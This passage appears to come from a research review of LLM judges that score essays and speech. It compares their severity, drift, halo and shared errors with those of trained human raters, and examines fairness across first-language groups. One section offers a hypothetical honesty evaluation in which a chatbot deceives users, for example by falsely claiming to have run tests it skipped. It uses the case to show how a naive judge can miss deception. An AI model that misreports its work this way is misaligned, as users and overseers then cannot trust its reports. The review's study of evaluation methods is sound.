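The measure of similarity was also crude. Before comparing the texts, the researchers used a standard list to delete common words, including "not", so "the grammar is not accurate" and "the grammar is accurate" would look the same. They also deleted Chinese characters, which removed any phrases that a rater had quoted from the email as evidence. The same rater had supplied some of the scored examples in the models' instructions, which could have made the models' reasons more like the rater's.

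Even a perfect match would show only that the model and the rater gave the same reasons. It's more useful to treat a reason as a prediction about what would change the score. If a judge takes a point off an email because its greeting was supposedly too casual, the developer can correct only the greeting and rerun the judge several times. If the score never changes, the greeting probably wasn't the reason.

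### A validity argument for an honesty judge

Suppose a developer wants to release the more honest of two chatbot versions. The developer asks each version 1,000 questions, and an LLM judge compares the answers with reference facts and counts the false statements. The developer considers the version with fewer false statements more honest.

The developer first needs to justify the choice of questions. Trivia would reveal little about honesty, because a false answer would serve no purpose. The developer should include situations where a false answer would please the user or hide a failure, such as when a user asks whether the chatbot ran tests that it had skipped.

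Next, the count has to be right. Without a record of what the chatbot did, the judge can't be used to check whether the tests took place. The developer should also compare the judge's verdicts with those of trained people, particularly on answers that mention a falsehood without endorsing it. *A Contradiction Judge Counted Reported Teammate Errors as Hallucinations* (2026) describes such a failure in a system of several AI agents. The judge looked for any statement that conflicted with the facts. When an agent correctly reported a teammate's mistake, the judge counted the mistake against the agent that reported it.

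A better model would not have solved the problem, because three capable judges produced the same error when the researchers scored their labels in the original way. The error was also more common under some of the conditions the study compared, so it biased the comparison instead of just adding noise.

The developer then has to show that the result would hold with other questions, other judges and differently worded instructions. This is fairly easy, since the developer can repeat the whole procedure as often as its budget allows.

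The step from the count to honesty is the weakest, because an honest person can be wrong and a liar can say something true by accident. Suppose the judge correctly finds 60 false statements from version A and 40 from version B. A repeats 50 of its 60 when asked the same questions in a neutral setting, so those look like sincere mistakes. The other 10 contradict its neutral answers. For B, only 5 look like sincere mistakes, and 35 contradict its neutral answers. Going by the count, the developer would release B, which appears to deceive users more than three times as often as A.

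More agreement with people wouldn't prevent this. People who saw only the answers and the reference facts would count 60 and 40 too.

The developer can look for the problem by testing predictions about how honesty scores should change. Chehbouni and colleagues list this kind of test as one form of evidence for validity. If the developer instructs a chatbot to deceive users, its honesty score should fall. If the developer gives the chatbot an out-of-date reference book, the chatbot will make more sincere mistakes, but its honesty score should stay about the same. A judge that counts false statements would pass the first test and fail the second.

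A better procedure would ask the chatbot each question several times in a neutral setting and count only the answers that contradict what it usually says there. This would still miss a chatbot that gives the same deceptive answer in both settings, or one that misleads people by leaving out an important fact. *Establishing Construct Validity in LLM Capability Benchmarks Requires Nomological Networks* criticises Messick's and Kane's approach, which requires evidence for an interpretation, for offering little help in working out what a complex quality such as morality is. Honesty in a chatbot is at least as hard to define as morality.

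The developer would also need evidence that the scores predict what the chatbot does with real users, and that choosing a version by score leaves those users better off. If the developer can't support the claim about honesty, the same judge's counts may still be a good measure of how often each version says something false, and the developer could report them as that.

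## How do LLM judges' errors differ from those of trained people?

Like trained examiners, LLM judges are prone to severity, halo and drift. But off-the-shelf judges can differ in strictness far more than well-matched examiners do, and a new version of a model can change every score at once. Different models often err in the same direction on the same answer, so a second model is a weaker check than a second person might be. Most of the evidence comes from written work, so it is only a rough guide to how LLM judges score speech.

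### How much strictness varies

Sunkavalli (2026), in *LLM Judges as Raters*, tested language models with the methods that testers use to evaluate human examiners. Twelve models from four providers marked 977 Portuguese essays, and 11 of them also marked 1,400 English essays. Each model marked each of its essays at least three times. Sunkavalli preregistered the study, writing down the hypotheses and main analysis before collecting the scores. All 12 models are older than the strongest ones of late 2026 (the Claude models stop at version 4.6), so the exact figures may be out of date.

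The Portuguese essays were practice for ENEM, Brazil's national secondary-school exam. Scores run from 0 to 1,000, with up to 200 points for each of five criteria. The judges' scores correlated about equally well with human scores, at between 0.47 and 0.56, but their average scores differed by as much as 219 points. On average, Llama 3.3 70B scored the essays 30 points higher than people did, and Claude Sonnet 4.6 scored them 189 points lower.

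Correlation does not measure such differences. Llama 4 Maverick and Sonnet 4.6 both correlated at 0.53 with human scores, yet Sonnet's scores were on average 149 points lower than Llama's. If the pass mark were 600, a student who passed with 680 from Llama might get about 530 from Sonnet and fail.

Each essay had only one human score, which came from a website that marks practice essays, so it is hard to say how harsh any LLM judge is compared with a trained panel. The 219-point spread is more reliable because it comes from comparing the judges with one another.

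Two trained raters scored each English essay. Their averages differed by about 1% of the scale, while the eleven LLM judges' averages spanned 15% to 33% of it, depending on the writing task. Eleven raters will nearly always span a wider range than two, but even after Sunkavalli allowed for this, the judges' severities were 8 to 15 times as spread out as the trained raters'.

Trained people aren't always so well matched in severity, though. The TestDaF's speaking raters spanned 2.85 logits, and Sunkavalli's judges spanned 2.72 on the Portuguese essays. Logits from different tests aren't strictly comparable, but the judges seem to have differed about as much as the raters did. So a developer who picks a judge without checking its severity takes much the same risk as a testing organisation that ignores harsh raters.

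### Correcting a harsh judge

Sunkavalli also tested the obvious correction. People score a set of essays (an anchor set), the developer subtracts the judge's average score from theirs, and the software adds the difference to every later score. With 100 anchor essays, the judges' typical error fell from 191 points to 160. Ten essays gave most of that improvement, lowering the error to 167.

The effect on pass-or-fail decisions was much larger. Amazon's Nova Lite scored essays 148 points too low on average. With a pass mark of 600, it wrongly failed 56% of all essays and wrongly passed 1%. After correction with 100 anchors, it wrongly failed 10% and wrongly passed 16%, so the total share of wrong decisions fell from 57% to 26%.

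Some of those may be human errors, since a judge's score counts as wrong here if it differs from a single human score. But the judges also did badly on an English task that two trained raters also scored. One rater failed only 4% of the essays while the other passed them. For the typical judge, without correction, the figure was 66%.

More elaborate corrections added little. Stretching the scores as well as shifting them reduced the typical error to 154 points, which Sunkavalli could not reliably distinguish from 160. A more flexible method did worse, at 178, probably because 100 essays were too few for it. Most of the remaining error comes from the judge's disagreement with people about particular essays, which no adjustment to the scale can remove. Sunkavalli added all the tests of remedies after the preregistered study, so they need repeating.

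Sunkavalli preregistered several predictions, and one that failed was that correcting for severity would change which judges agreed best with people. Sixteen pairs of judges swapped places in the ranking, but no swap was larger than chance could produce. The test could only have detected swaps of about 0.11 or more in quadratic weighted kappa (QWK), so smaller effects are possible. Severity matters to a student who needs to reach a pass mark, but there is no good evidence yet that it misleads developers choosing between judges.

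### Strictness depends on the task

A judge's severity on one task is a poor guide to its severity on another. Llama 3.3 70B was the only lenient judge on the Portuguese essays, but it marked the English ones too low by an average of 19% of the scale. Even on the same essays, asking for one overall score instead of five separate ones made some judges much harsher and others more lenient. Rewording the rubric barely changed the judges' order of severity on the Portuguese essays but changed it considerably on the English ones.

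Automated scorers also differ in whether they are more lenient or stricter than people. In *Using Large Language Models to Assess Teachers' Pedagogical Content Knowledge* (2025), an LLM was the most lenient scorer, an older kind of machine-learning model was the strictest, and people were in between. The judge in Zhu's experiment was also lenient.

Sachdeva and Boudol (2026), in *Rating the Raters*, had nine LLMs answer ten questions about social-media comments, on a scale of offensiveness from disrespect to calls for genocide. All nine rated comments as hateful more readily than the median human rater did. Across a larger group of 33 models, the more capable ones tended to do so less readily, which put them closer to the human raters.

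Sachdeva and Boudol then reversed the order of the questions. This made the four least capable of the nine models significantly less likely to choose the more hateful of two neighbouring answers. For GPT-OSS 120B, the odds of doing so fell by nearly half. The stronger models showed no clear effect, which suggests that this sensitivity to question order may fade as models improve.

They also found that the judges used some answer options oddly. On a working scale, moving a rater from "agree" to "strongly agree" should take a more hateful comment than moving one from "disagree" to "agree". For the questions on dehumanisation, violence and genocide, these steps were out of order, even though the judges mostly agreed with one another. Human raters had also misused the genocide scale, and the researchers who built the collection had reduced it to two options.

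*Exploring LLM Autoscoring Reliability in Large-Scale Writing Assessments Using Generalizability Theory* (Song, Lee and Jiao, 2025) seems to contradict Sunkavalli on strictness. Two human raters and seven older language models scored stories and emails by 30 learners of Chinese, and the two people differed in overall strictness more than the models did.

Two people are too few for a good estimate of how much human raters differ. The models had also received scored examples, which may have made their scoring more alike, whereas Sunkavalli's judges worked from a rubric. But the most likely explanation is that the study measured overall strictness separately from strictness on particular tasks. Although the models showed no measurable difference in overall strictness on the emails, the variance in their strictness on particular email tasks was 0.188, compared with 0.004 for the people. A model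 could be harsh on one email and lenient on the next, and the two would cancel out in its average. A student who writes only one email would still be affected by that harshness or leniency. The two studies therefore disagree less than they seem to.

### Too generous to weak work, too harsh on strong work

Some LLM judges squeeze scores towards the middle of the scale. Corsi, Abo-Tabik and colleagues (2026), in *Machine—human agreement in marking undergraduate assignments*, found this in GPT-5.4, Claude Opus 4.6 and Gemini 3 Flash, the three models they tested. The models marked 761 psychology assignments from three British universities from 0 to 100. When two assignments were 10 points apart in human marks, the models' marks typically differed by only 2.5 to 3 points. On average, the models gave about 12 points too many to work that people had marked below 50, and about 12 too few to first-class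 work.

These figures partly reflect errors in the human marks. Very low marks are often too low, through chance or a harsh marker, so even a perfect judge would tend to score those essays higher. But this can't explain the whole effect. In the studies of university marking that Corsi and colleagues cite for comparison, two human markers' marks correlate at between 0.47 and 0.93. Even at 0.47, by a rough calculation, a perfect judge's marks would differ by 4.7 points between essays whose human marks differed by 10.

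Sunkavalli dealt with the problem more directly by sorting the English essays by one rater's scores and comparing the judges with the other rater, whose errors did not affect the sorting. On two of the four writing tasks, all 11 judges were relatively generous to weak essays and harsh on strong ones. The pattern was absent on a third task and reversed on the fourth, which asked for long stories.

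Debate speeches seem to be another exception. In *Debatable Intelligence*, Sternlicht, Gera and colleagues (2025) had 23 models rate the text of 631 speeches from 1 to 5, without audio. Fifteen people had rated each speech. The stronger models ranked the speeches much as people did but gave lower scores, especially to speeches that computers had written or assembled. Qwen 2.5 72B exaggerated the difference between good and bad speeches. It gave human experts' speeches an average of about 4, the same as people did, but gave speeches by GPT-2, a primitive language model from 2019, about 1.5, almost two points less than people did.

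Sternlicht and colleagues suggest that averaging 15 people's ratings may have smoothed out their extremes. Averaging does narrow the spread of scores for individual speeches, but it wouldn't raise a whole group's average by two points. The LLM judges therefore do seem to have been harsher than people on the weak speeches.

Corsi and colleagues warned three models that LLMs tend to squeeze marks into the middle of the scale and told them to avoid it, but none improved and Claude became slightly less accurate. Adding 3.9 points to each of Claude's marks afterwards cut its average error from 7.4 points to 6.7, but also stretching the marks to match the human spread raised the error to 7.6. Developers have to test for squeezing on each task, because the studies' findings conflict on when it occurs.

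### When a new version arrives

Human raters change how they score gradually and separately, so many of the changes should cancel out across a large pool. When a company replaces the model it uses as a judge, every score can change at once in the same direction.

Sunkavalli compared five pairs of older and newer models on the same Portuguese essays. Severity changed in all five.

| Change of model | Change in average score (out of 1,000) |
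|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4 to 4.5 | +45 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 to 4.6 | −133 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 to 4.6 | −19 |
| Amazon Nova Lite to Nova 2 Lite | +125 |
| Llama 3.3 70B to Llama 4 Maverick | −71 |

Model versions differ unpredictably in how harshly they mark, even within one family. Sonnet became more lenient and then much harsher. If a school marked essays with Sonnet 4.5 last year and Sonnet 4.6 this year, the average would appear to fall by 133 points even if students wrote equally well in both years, and the school might blame its teachers. Sunkavalli found that correcting each version with 100 anchor essays would remove this false decline, usually to within 13 points.

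Agreement with people, measured by QWK, changed along with severity in four of the five pairs, contrary to the preregistered prediction that severity would shift while agreement stayed the same. A developer who tracked QWK would therefore often notice that something had changed, but couldn't tell from QWK alone whether the judge had become harsher or more lenient, or by how much.

A better check is to have the old and new versions score the same anchor essays and compare their average scores. With 20 essays, this check had at least an 86% chance of catching each of the four larger changes and raised a false alarm about 5% of the time. Reliably catching the 19-point change in Opus took about 100 essays.

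The developer needs to save the old version's scores in advance, because a provider can cut off access to it. Sunkavalli lost access to Sonnet 4 this way partway through the study, so only 11 judges marked the English essays. All the models ran on one hosting platform, so some of the differences between versions may come from how the platform ran them rather than from the models. Someone who uses a judge through such a platform would see the same differences either way.

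### Five calls or five judges

A developer who doubts a judge's score can run the judge again and average the results, or pay for a different judge. The developer can use Sunkavalli's figures to work out which is better. Variance, the average squared difference from the mean, measures how much each source contributes to the differences between scores on the Portuguese essays.

| Source of the differences | Variance | Does calling one judge repeatedly reduce it? | Does adding judges reduce it? |
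|---|---|---|---|
| Real differences between essays on the same topic | 13,716 | No, and it shouldn't | No, and it shouldn't |
| Some judges are harsher than others | 4,048 | No | Yes |
| Some judges are harsher on particular topics | 245 | No | Yes |
| Judges react differently to particular essays | 3,471 | No | Yes |
| The same judge gives the same essay different scores | 1,877 | Yes | Yes |

Dependability is the share of the variance that comes from real differences between essays:

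dependability = essay variance ÷ (essay variance + error variance)

The four kinds of error add up to 9,641. For one call to one judge, dependability is 13,716 ÷ (13,716 + 9,641), or about 0.59. If the developer called the same judge endlessly, only the 1,877 would disappear, and dependability would rise to 0.64. If five judges each scored the essay once, all four kinds of error would shrink to a fifth, and dependability would be 0.88.

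Calling the same judge five times would cost about as much as calling five similarly priced judges once each, but would give a dependability of only 0.63. The typical error is about 98 points for a single call, 88 points for unlimited calls to one judge, and 44 points for one call to each of five judges.

Sunkavalli reports that every judge reached 0.80 with one or two calls, but that figure counts only the last row of the table as error. It shows that a judge's scores are consistent, as a harsh examiner's might be. Against human scores, even the best judge's average was less accurate than a second trained rater on three of the four English tasks.

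Much of a judge's inconsistency also comes from temperature, the setting that controls how much randomness the model uses. Corsi and colleagues found that repeated marks were almost identical at a temperature of 0. Getting the same answer from a judge five times is therefore very little evidence that the answer is right.

Severity matters less if the developer only wants to rank essays on the same topic, because the first two kinds of error then affect every essay equally. Dependability for such rankings is 0.72 with one call and 0.93 with five judges.

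More test questions don't solve the problem either. *Ask Which, Not How Good* (2026) applies the same kind of analysis to benchmarks, where an LLM judge scores several AI systems on many questions. If the judge favours one system, perhaps because the two write alike, it will keep favouring that system however many questions the developer adds, and only adding judges reduces this error.

### Mistakes that judges share

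The 0.88 figure measures how closely five judges would match the average of infinitely many similar judges, but that average could itself be wrong.

Sunkavalli's 12 judges scored the Portuguese essays 88 points lower than people did, on average. If the human scores are right, averaging the scores of 1,000 such judges would still give a result about 88 points too low. This gap doesn't appear in the table of variances because it doesn't make the judges differ from one another. On the English essays, all 11 judges were harsher than the trained raters on all four tasks.

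Half of Sunkavalli's judges were versions of Claude, and related models may share more errors. But Corsi and colleagues used models from three companies, and all three erred in the same direction on 63.4% of the assignments. If their errors had been unrelated, this would have happened on 18.8%. Averaging the three models was no more accurate than using the best one, but it meant the researchers did not have to guess which would be best at each university.

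This evidence is weaker than it looks because each assignment had only one human mark. If the marker was too generous, all three models would appear too harsh. The models might sometimes agree with each other because they are right and the marker is wrong. Several human marks for each assignment would have helped show whether the models or the marker was wrong.

Two other findings still suggest that the models share mistakes. The models agreed with one another most at Manchester Metropolitan University, where they agreed with people least. Measurable features of the writing, together with the university it came from, explained 32% to 37% of the variation in each model's marks but only 11% in human marks. The models tended to give higher marks to writing with more complex sentences, while sentence complexity had no detectable effect on human marks.

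A panel of LLM judges protects against one judge's peculiarities but does little about errors that most models share, because comparing the judges with one another can't correct an error they all make. Anchor essays with human scores can correct a shared offset, where all the judges score too high or too low by about the same amount. They can also help with errors that follow a known pattern.

Human raters can also share biases. Mixing people and models may help because a person and a model are less likely to make the same mistakes than two raters of the same kind. With two raters and two tasks of each type, Song and colleagues estimated a reliability of 0.81 for people and 0.71 for models. One person and two models were more reliable than three models. But on the emails, adding a second model to one person and one model made the result worse, because the models then had two-thirds of the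 weight.

### Do judges show more halo than people?

Nobody knows yet whether LLM judges show more halo than trained people. Sunkavalli's preregistered analysis suggested they might. It measured how closely a rater's scores for the five criteria rose and fell together after allowing for each essay's quality. The average was 0.26 for LLM judges and 0.15 for human raters, just enough to meet the standard Sunkavalli had set in advance.

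But the judges' figure came from Portuguese essays and the people's from English essays scored on different criteria. When Sunkavalli had the judges score the same English essays as the raters, on the same criteria, every judge showed less halo than the more halo-prone of the two raters on both writing tasks.

The measurement is also unreliable. The same human raters scored between 0 and 0.26 when Sunkavalli analysed them alone, but between 0.36 and 0.59 when the analysis included the LLM judges. Sunkavalli considers the question open, and a new preregistered comparison on the same essays could help settle it.

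Reducing halo is still worthwhile if people will use the separate scores. Sunkavalli had six cheap judges score each of the five criteria in a separate call. This cut the typical halo from 0.31 to 0.16 and worked for five of the six judges, but it requires five calls instead of one.

*Towards Self-Referential Analytic Assessment* (Bannò, Knill and Gales, 2026) shows why correlations can hide the problem. The study used 140 English essays that 80 trained raters had each scored for ten qualities, and kept only the 12 raters who were consistent on every scale. When an LLM was asked only for an overall score, that score sometimes correlated more closely with human scores for a particular quality, such as logic, than the LLM's own score for that quality did. So, as with Uehara's fluency formula, a judge's agreement with people about logic doesn't show that it assessed logic.

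Bannò and colleagues tested whether a rater could identify each learner's strengths and weaknesses relative to that learner's own average. A judge that gives a learner the same score for every quality fails this test, however well it ranks the learners. LLMs tended to be better than a single human rater at finding weaknesses, while people were better at finding strengths. A student who relied on an LLM for feedback might therefore hear less about what to keep doing.

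### What people and models find hard

An LLM judge that ranks answers much as people do may still struggle with different answers than they do. In *Evaluating LLM-as-a-Judge Beyond Score Alignment*, Cong, Hahn and colleagues (2026) compared eight people with 17 small open models on 1,600 summaries of news articles. They used the many-facet Rasch model to predict each rating from the summary's quality, the rater's severity and the criterion. They treated a case as hard if the actual ratings were far from the predictions.

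With only the three expert raters and the seven largest models, the two groups' estimates of quality had a correlation of 0.69, but their estimates of which cases were hard had a correlation of just 0.09. With all the raters and models, 75% of the ratings for factual consistency counted as hard for the models and 51% for people. For coherence, the figures were 35% and 57%. Checking facts means comparing the summary with the article line by line, which small models may do badly. None of the models had more than 14 billion parameters, so larger ones might be more like people.

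A developer therefore can't assume that a judge is reliable wherever people find the decision easy. Zhu's results show that it can help to check which checklist lines the judge often gets wrong. Five of the 130 lines accounted for 25 of the judge's 85 errors, so rewriting those five could remove many of the errors.

Han, Shin and colleagues (2026), in *How Trustworthy Are LLM-as-Judge Ratings for Interpretive Responses?*, examined what an LLM judge and trained people disagreed about. They had language models write one-sentence interpretations of remarks from interviews with maths teachers. Trained people and Claude 3.5 Sonnet, by then an old model, rated the same 60 interpretations.

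One interviewer exclaimed that something was "a lot", and the interpretation described the interviewer as astonished. People gave this interpretation 4.89 out of 5. The judge gave it the equivalent of 2, on the grounds that it added information the speaker hadn't stated. In another case, a teacher said little more than "for math teacher", and the interpretation described extensive experience as an educator. People gave this interpretation 2.22, and the judge gave it 5.

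Han and colleagues chose these examples because the disagreement was large, so they aren't typical. But the examples suggest that the judge penalised sensible inferences and rewarded sentences that merely stayed on topic. The judge also gave 59 of the 60 interpretations the top score for coherence, because it counted anything without a contradiction as coherent. An examiner who did this would probably need retraining, while a developer could give the judge a stricter definition of coherence and test it again.

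### What is known about speech

Very little of this has an equivalent for judges that listen to recordings. *Audio-Aware Large Language Models as Judges for Speaking Styles* (2025) compared two such judges with human raters on how well AI voices followed style instructions. Gemini 2.5 Pro's scores correlated with individual human raters' scores at 0.64 on average, slightly above the 0.60 between pairs of human raters, while GPT-4o's correlated at only 0.36. The choice of judge clearly matters, but these correlations don't measure how severely the judges scored.

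LLM judges that listen to recordings may avoid low scores. The untuned speech LLM that Parikh and colleagues tested on Mandarin speakers' English never scored prosody below 5 out of 10, although human raters did. The table compares the main error patterns. "Untested" means that none of these studies measured the pattern in listening judges.

| Error | Trained people | LLM judges of text | LLM judges of speech |
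|---|---|---|---|
| Differences in severity | About 1% of the scale between well-matched essay raters, but 2.85 logits across the TestDaF's speaking raters | 15% to 33% of the scale on English essays | Untested |
| Severity that depends on the task | Noticeable in about 15% of rater-task pairings in the TestDaF speaking test | Common, and rewording the rubric can change which judges are strictest | Untested |
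| Squeezing scores together | Some raters do it | Common, but absent or reversed on some tasks | One untuned model avoided low scores |
| Changes over time | Each rater changes separately | A new version can move every score at once, by up to 133 points in 1,000 | Untested |
| Halo | Common | Present, with no good evidence that it is worse than in people | Untested |
| Inconsistency when scoring the same answer again | Not compared in these studies | Small, and smaller still at low temperature | Small for Gemini 2.5 Pro across three temperatures |
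| Errors shared between raters | Possible, for example over accents | Three models erred in the same direction on 63% of assignments | Untested |
| Effect of question order | Not compared in these studies | Clear in four weaker models out of nine | Untested |

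## Do automated scores treat groups of speakers fairly?

An automated scorer can agree closely with examiners overall and still favour speakers of one language over speakers of another. Testing organisations check for this by comparing scores between groups, usually by first language, country or gender. They might find any of three kinds of gap, each with a different meaning.

### Three kinds of gap

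A gap between two groups' average scores is not by itself evidence of bias. In *The many dimensions of algorithmic fairness in educational applications*, Loukina, Madnani and Zechner (2019) studied 26,710 recorded answers from a large English speaking test, with 742 speakers of each of six languages. Human raters gave German speakers an average of 3.35 on a scale from 1 to 4, and Japanese speakers 2.29. This gap may reflect a real difference in how well the two groups speak English, because German is much closer to English than Japanese is, and the two countries teach English differently.

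A matched gap means that equally able speakers from different groups get different scores. This is what testers usually mean by bias.

An accuracy gap means the machine makes larger errors for one group than for others. The errors may cancel out in the group's average, but more of its members get scores they don't deserve.

Suppose groups A and B are the same size, and the human scores in each group follow a bell curve with an average of 0 and a standard deviation of 1. A machine starts with each speaker's human score, then adds 0.3 for group A and subtracts 0.3 for group B. The pass mark is 0.

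| | Group A | Group B | Everyone |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average human score | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Average machine score | +0.3 | −0.3 | 0 |
| Size of the machine's error | 0.3 | 0.3 | 0.3 |
| Pass rate with examiners | 50% | 50% | 50% |
| Pass rate with the machine | 62% | 38% | 50% |

The overall average hasn't changed. The variance of the machine's scores is 1 + 0.3², or 1.09, so their correlation with the human scores is 1 ÷ √1.09, or about 0.96. That is far above the usual minimum of 0.70. Every error is the same size, so there is no accuracy gap between the groups. The bias shows up only when someone compares the direction of the errors in the two groups.

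### When averages mislead

The usual check is to calculate the difference between the average machine score and the average human score for each group. Under Williamson and colleagues' guidelines, a difference of more than 0.1 standard deviations needs a closer look. The machine in the example would be far above that threshold.

ETS has made comparisons like this for years. *Comparison of Human and Machine Scoring of Essays* (Bridgeman, Trapani and Attali, 2012) compared human and machine essay scores by gender, ethnicity and country. *Understanding Mean Score Differences Between the e‐rater Automated Scoring Engine and Humans* (Ramineni and Williamson, 2018) investigated why ETS's essay scorer and people gave notably different average scores to some groups on the GRE, the graduate school admissions test.

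But the check can flag a machine that has no bias. Loukina and colleagues simulated one by adding random errors to the human scores, without using any information about the speakers. It still appeared to score German speakers 0.13 standard deviations too low and Japanese speakers 0.11 too high. An imperfect machine pulls scores towards the middle, which lowered the German speakers' scores because 41% of their answers had the top score. When the researchers compared groups with the same mix of human scores, the differences fell below 0.02.

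A very bad scorer can also look fair when judged by its average errors. Another simulated scorer used only the speaker's native country and the country where they took the test. Its average error was nearly the same for every group because it had learned what each group usually scored. A fluent speaker from a low-scoring country would have had no chance of a high score. The problem became visible when the analysis accounted for each answer's human score, because first language then explained a further 21% of the variation in the scorer's errors.

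Pulling scores towards the middle may also explain part of a widely reported result about school essays. According to The Hechinger Report, ETS had GPT-4o score 13,121 essays on a scale from 1 to 6. GPT-4o gave an average of 2.8, compared with 3.7 from people, and marked Asian American pupils' essays down by about an extra quarter of a point. But people had given these pupils an average of 4.3, and a model that marks strong essays down more than weak ones would lower their scores more whatever their background. To find out whether GPT-4o was biased, we would need to compare pupils whose essays were equally good.

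### When equal scores don't mean equal ability

Loukina and colleagues made this kind of comparison with a real speech-scoring engine similar to SpeechRater. The engine's scores correlated with human scores at 0.71. Compared with Spanish speakers whose answers had the same human scores, German speakers received 0.20 points more from the engine on the four-point scale, while Japanese speakers received 0.31 less, Chinese speakers 0.12 less and Korean speakers 0.10 less. Arabic speakers showed no clear difference. Before answers were matched by human score, the engine had seemed slightly harsh on German speakers.

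These gaps probably overstate the bias, because the human scores were unreliable. Only one person scored most of the answers, and when two people scored the same answer, their scores had a correlation of only 0.66. If a German speaker and a Japanese speaker both got a 3, the German speaker's answer is more likely to have been scored too low, because German speakers usually do better than that, and the Japanese speaker's is more likely to have been scored too high. A machine that judged both answers correctly would therefore tend to score the German speaker higher.

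By a rough calculation from the published figures, an unbiased machine of this accuracy would score German speakers about 0.14 higher than Spanish speakers, and Japanese speakers about 0.20 lower than Spanish speakers. It would also produce nearly all of the Chinese and Korean gaps. If the raters' errors were random, about a third of the German and Japanese gaps remains unexplained.

The researchers tried two remedies, one of which was to remove 43 of the engine's 77 features and keep those that varied least by first language among speakers with the same human score. This reduced the share of the variation in errors that first language explained after matching from 6.2% to 3.0%. But it also lowered the correlation with human scores from 0.71 to 0.67 and increased the differences between groups without matching.

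Training a separate machine for each language removed the unmatched differences but more than doubled the matched difference, to 13.5%, so two equally good speakers would be more likely to get different scores because of where they came from. A testing organisation may not be able to remove every kind of difference at once, and for an international test the matched difference matters most.

### Matching on something else

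*Does BERT Exacerbate Gender or L1 Biases in Automated English Speaking Assessment?* (Kwako, Wan and colleagues, 2023) studied 15,000 American schoolchildren learning English. It compared the speaking scores of pupils who had done about equally well in listening, reading and writing, so that the matching didn't rely on speaking scores that might be biased.

Among 6,623 pupils in grades 9 to 12, the human marks already showed a moderate matched gap, averaging 0.20 standard deviations between Spanish speakers and speakers from each of nine other language groups. A text network trained on these marks widened the gap by only 0.025 standard deviations, and the researchers could not distinguish the machine's gap from the human one for any single language group. Among 8,377 pupils in grades 2 and 3, the gap in human marks was weak, and the machine did not measurably widen it. Gender gaps were weak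 in both age groups.

This is good evidence that the machine added very little bias, but weaker evidence that the human marks were biased, because pupils who read equally well may not speak equally well. In the older group, nearly all the other language groups did better at speaking than matched Spanish speakers. The Spanish speakers may have had less need to speak English, for example if more of their classmates shared their language. The gap was also larger for longer answers, perhaps because they reveal more of the real differences in speaking, or because they give raters more room for bias.

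Wilkens and colleagues also found no bias by language, gender or task in the systems they tested on French certification essays. But Gayed (2026), in *Investigating first-language bias in LLM-based automated essay scoring*, found a large and consistent pattern in English essays. Gayed tested a version of Google's Gemma 3 model that had been trained on 480 scored essays. The test set was 12,100 TOEFL essays, 1,100 from each of 11 first languages, which ETS had sorted into low, medium and high bands.

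Among essays in the same band, the model scored those by German speakers 0.55 standard deviations above average and those by Japanese and Korean speakers 0.34 below. Of the essays that ETS rated low, the model placed 52% of those by German, French, Italian and Spanish speakers in a higher band, compared with 34% of those by Japanese, Korean and Chinese speakers.

The model put 76.5% of German speakers' essays and 79.1% of Japanese speakers' essays in the right band, but its errors differed between the groups. It tended to put German speakers' medium essays too high and Japanese speakers' high essays too low. A developer who compared only the two groups' accuracy would have missed this pattern.

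But essays in the same band may have differed in quality. ETS put 61% of German speakers' essays in the high band but only 17% of Japanese speakers', so German speakers' medium essays were probably closer to the top of the medium band than Japanese speakers' were. Gayed could not test this because the public collection gives only the bands. The study therefore has the same weakness as the ETS speech comparison, which may be why both found similar patterns. New human scores on a finer scale, from several raters, would help show how much of the gap is bias.

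### Where bias could come from

If a group is rare in the training data, as Thai speakers might be, a model may not learn which features of their speech matter. But more examples don't guarantee fair scores. Loukina and colleagues trained the scoring model on equal numbers of speakers from all six languages and still found gaps. Gayed's training set contained 56 essays by Korean speakers and 52 by Spanish speakers, yet the model scored the Korean speakers low for their band and the Spanish speakers slightly high.

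Speech recognition is a second possible cause, since a wrongly transcribed word can lower a score for grammar or relevance. *Towards Fair ASR For Second Language Speakers Using Fairness Prompted Finetuning* (2025) examined 26 second-language English accents and found differences that stay hidden when researchers treat all accents as one group. However, large recognition gaps don't always lead to unfair scores. In the older group of American pupils, the recogniser got 9.1% of words wrong for Arabic speakers and 26.3% for Vietnamese speakers, but the machine's scores for Vietnamese speakers still did not clearly differ from the human scores. Recognition errors might well matter more in a test that graded pronunciation or gave feedback on single words.

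Networks that receive the recording can also pick up the speaker's accent directly. *Bias Analysis of L2 Speaking Assessment Systems Using Concept Activation Vectors* (Labroo, Qian and Knill, 2026) tested whether this affects scores. The researchers trained a simple classifier to tell from a network's internal numbers whether, for example, a speaker was a woman. They then calculated whether shifting those numbers in the "female" direction would raise or lower the score.

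One study used data from 1,657 speakers who took the BULATS test. From the internal representations of a grader built on Whisper, which uses both sound and text, a classifier could identify a speaker's gender with 85% accuracy and whether their first language was Dutch or Gujarati with about 89%, compared with 50% for guessing. But the directions for these traits in the representations were almost unrelated to the direction that raised the score. So a network can contain information about someone's accent without using it to score them.

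This is encouraging, but the test may not be sensitive enough to detect a small bias. At the same point in the network, the direction for better English was also only weakly related to the score, even though a grader should respond to better English.

A grader that received only transcripts contained less information about gender and first language, but its score was much more closely related to the direction for Dutch. Examiners had scored Dutch speakers 0.82 points higher than everyone else on a scale from 0 to 6, so that direction may have largely reflected good English. We can't tell from this whether the grader would score a Dutch speaker higher than someone with a different first language who spoke English equally well.

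Small numbers of speakers limit many of these checks. Uehara compared the fluency formula with human ratings separately for each first language, and the correlations ranged from 0.40 to 0.94. But each group had only 18 to 20 speakers, so the true value of the lowest correlation could plausibly be anywhere from −0.16 to 0.85.

### Bias in the human marks

Bias that a machine learns from human marks is the hardest kind to detect, because the machine's scores will agree with the raters' scores. Winke, Gass and Myford (2013), in *Raters' L2 background as a potential source of bias in rating oral performance*, had 107 raters score 432 TOEFL speech samples from 72 people, divided equally between Spanish, Chinese and Korean speakers. Raters who had learned Spanish were more lenient with Spanish speakers, and those who had learned Chinese were more lenient with Chinese speakers. The researchers reported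 no such effect for Korean.

In *The Relationship Between Raters' Prior Language Study and the Evaluation* (Winke, Gass and Myford, 2011), a candidate's score depended partly on which languages her rater had studied, even after the raters had received four hours of training. This may not be leniency, since someone who knows Spanish may simply understand a Spanish accent better.

Splitting a candidate's answers between raters reduces the effect, but a machine trained on their marks could make it permanent. If many of the raters had learned Spanish and few had learned Chinese, the machine might score every Spanish speaker who took the test slightly too high.

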